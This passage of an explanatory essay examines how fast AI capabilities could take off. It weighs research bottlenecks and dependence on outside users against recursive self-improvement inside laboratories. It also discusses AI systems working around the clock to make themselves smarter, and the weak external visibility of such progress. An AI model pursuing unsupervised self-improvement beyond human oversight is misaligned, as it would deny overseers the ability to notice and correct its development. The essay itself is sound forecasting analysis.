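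Nobody knows which of these applies to AI. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start duplicating one another's work.

Two things limit how far a laboratory can divide up AI research. First, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. AI may be much better at this than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records. Second, some experiments depend on earlier ones. If a discovery takes 20 experiments in a row and each runs for three days, it takes 60 days whether one researcher works on it or a million. A million researchers could follow many more lines of research at once, but to finish any one of them sooner they would need faster chips or a way to skip some of the experiments.

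Waiting for an outsider lengthens the chain in the same way. If each of the 20 experiments also needed a two-day answer from a contractor, the discovery would take 100 days. Trammell's limit would apply even in a laboratory that never dealt with outsiders, so a slow takeoff wouldn't by itself be evidence that external waits were the cause.

### Learning from the outside world

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's progress depends on the world outside the laboratory. In a World Bank talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages: new methods (such as language models), products built on them (such as AI code editors), early use, and the slower changes people and organisations make to benefit from those products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each stage to have its own speed limit.

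The last two stages are slow for reasons that appear throughout mortgage lending, medicine and software. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that even AI that improves itself won't become superintelligent, because better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. There is much more evidence that outsiders slow deployment than that they slow building. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does become able to improve itself.

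In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, Narayanan explained why building AI systems might need outsiders. A company can't find all the ways a travel-booking agent fails until the agent has worked for real customers, who may be reluctant to let it practise on them. Narayanan thought AI could learn to handle unusual cases by itself, but often only by doing real tasks in real organisations, where mistakes can do much more harm than a bad draft of a research summary.

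Cotra asked whether AI might learn most of what it needs from games, code, simulations and work inside its own company. She suggested that 10 million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. A company that could collect 1,000 real examples a day would then wait ten days instead of 27 years. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how AI could need the outside world without waiting very long for it.

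Practice in simulations could also reduce the number of feedback rounds an AI needs. If it needed two 14-day rounds with outside users instead of ten, the wait would fall from 140 days to 28. Cotra's argument holds only if skills carry over from simulations to real work. Narayanan agreed that such carryover would count strongly against a speed limit, and said the most convincing test would be to develop a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, mostly in a laboratory.

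AI has become extremely good at mathematics without learning from customers. A proof checker can immediately verify whether a proof is correct, but nothing comparable exists for planning a wedding or handling a legal dispute. AI research is somewhere in between. A laboratory can measure on its own machines whether a new training method lowers loss, but it may need outside experts to judge whether the resulting model gives better medical advice.

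### Improving without outsiders

The contrary view is that AI needs only to become good at AI research, and can do this almost entirely inside the laboratory. This view goes back to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Eliezer Yudkowsky extended Good's argument and popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", according to Cunningham and colleagues.

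The argument is that once AI can do AI research, a laboratory can use each better model to find better algorithms, and use those almost immediately to train the next model. *AI 2027* concentrates on software because a new chip design, unlike a new algorithm, has to wait for a factory. Customers and regulators don't normally delay this loop, so on this argument slow hospitals and cautious banks affect how soon people benefit from AI but not how capable it becomes.

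*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from 2026, describes a possible future in which each leading American laboratory's effective workforce grows from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Most of that workforce is AI systems that run around the clock and work only on making themselves smarter.

The argument is convincing about customers and regulators, because AI laboratories now wait so little for outsiders, but it is weaker on whether the loop can keep accelerating. Even without outsiders, the loop can slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues work out what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with no additional people or computing power. Each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports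 from AI companies' engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the loop was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger. This estimate is rough and leaves out the extra chips that AI companies keep buying.

Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If AI makes only one of them more efficient, progress may be very fast until the other accounts for nearly all of the cost. If each process started with half of the cost, total efficiency could at most double, as under Amdahl's law. Someone who measured the speedup during the spurt might expect it to continue.

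A laboratory could run short of outside help in this way too. It might improve everything that its own machines can measure, and then need new data from doctors or a new kind of chip for the next improvement. The early acceleration would be real but a poor guide to how long a takeoff could continue without outsiders.

### Ability in the laboratory and effects outside it

Some of the forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because they use "takeoff" for different things. *AI 2027* forecasts what AI can do, while Jones and Tonetti forecast income. If a superhuman coder designed a drug on its first day and superintelligence arrived 1.8 years later, the drug would probably still be in trials, because trials and regulatory review take about seven years at today's average speeds.

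Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. If research on algorithms is easy to check and most other work isn't, the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, and a laboratory could have an AI that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at legal work.

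Even broadly capable AI might take a long time to affect economic growth. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks limit progress within each field of research, and slow fields limit the whole economy. A tenfold speedup in software would do little for growth if construction and health care carried on as before.

For safety, where AI first has a large effect may matter more than when it has transformed every industry. Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up AI research and put little effort into products, so the public would see only modest products until a far more capable system appeared. Because criminals don't wait for a regulator's approval, caution at hospitals and law firms wouldn't protect anyone from the earliest harmful uses.

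Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he expected companies to need widespread use of their products to make AI more capable. He also preferred to guard against particular dangers directly. For example, governments could make a biological attack harder by screening orders for the materials needed to make a pathogen. This would deliberately add an external wait that would delay an attacker however quickly AI could plan the attack.

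Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if outsiders could see AI companies letting AI lead teams and make purchasing decisions. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Both wanted companies to reveal more about how they use AI internally. National income would be a late and unreliable sign of a takeoff that began inside a laboratory, so forecasters would need the companies' own records to recognise one early.
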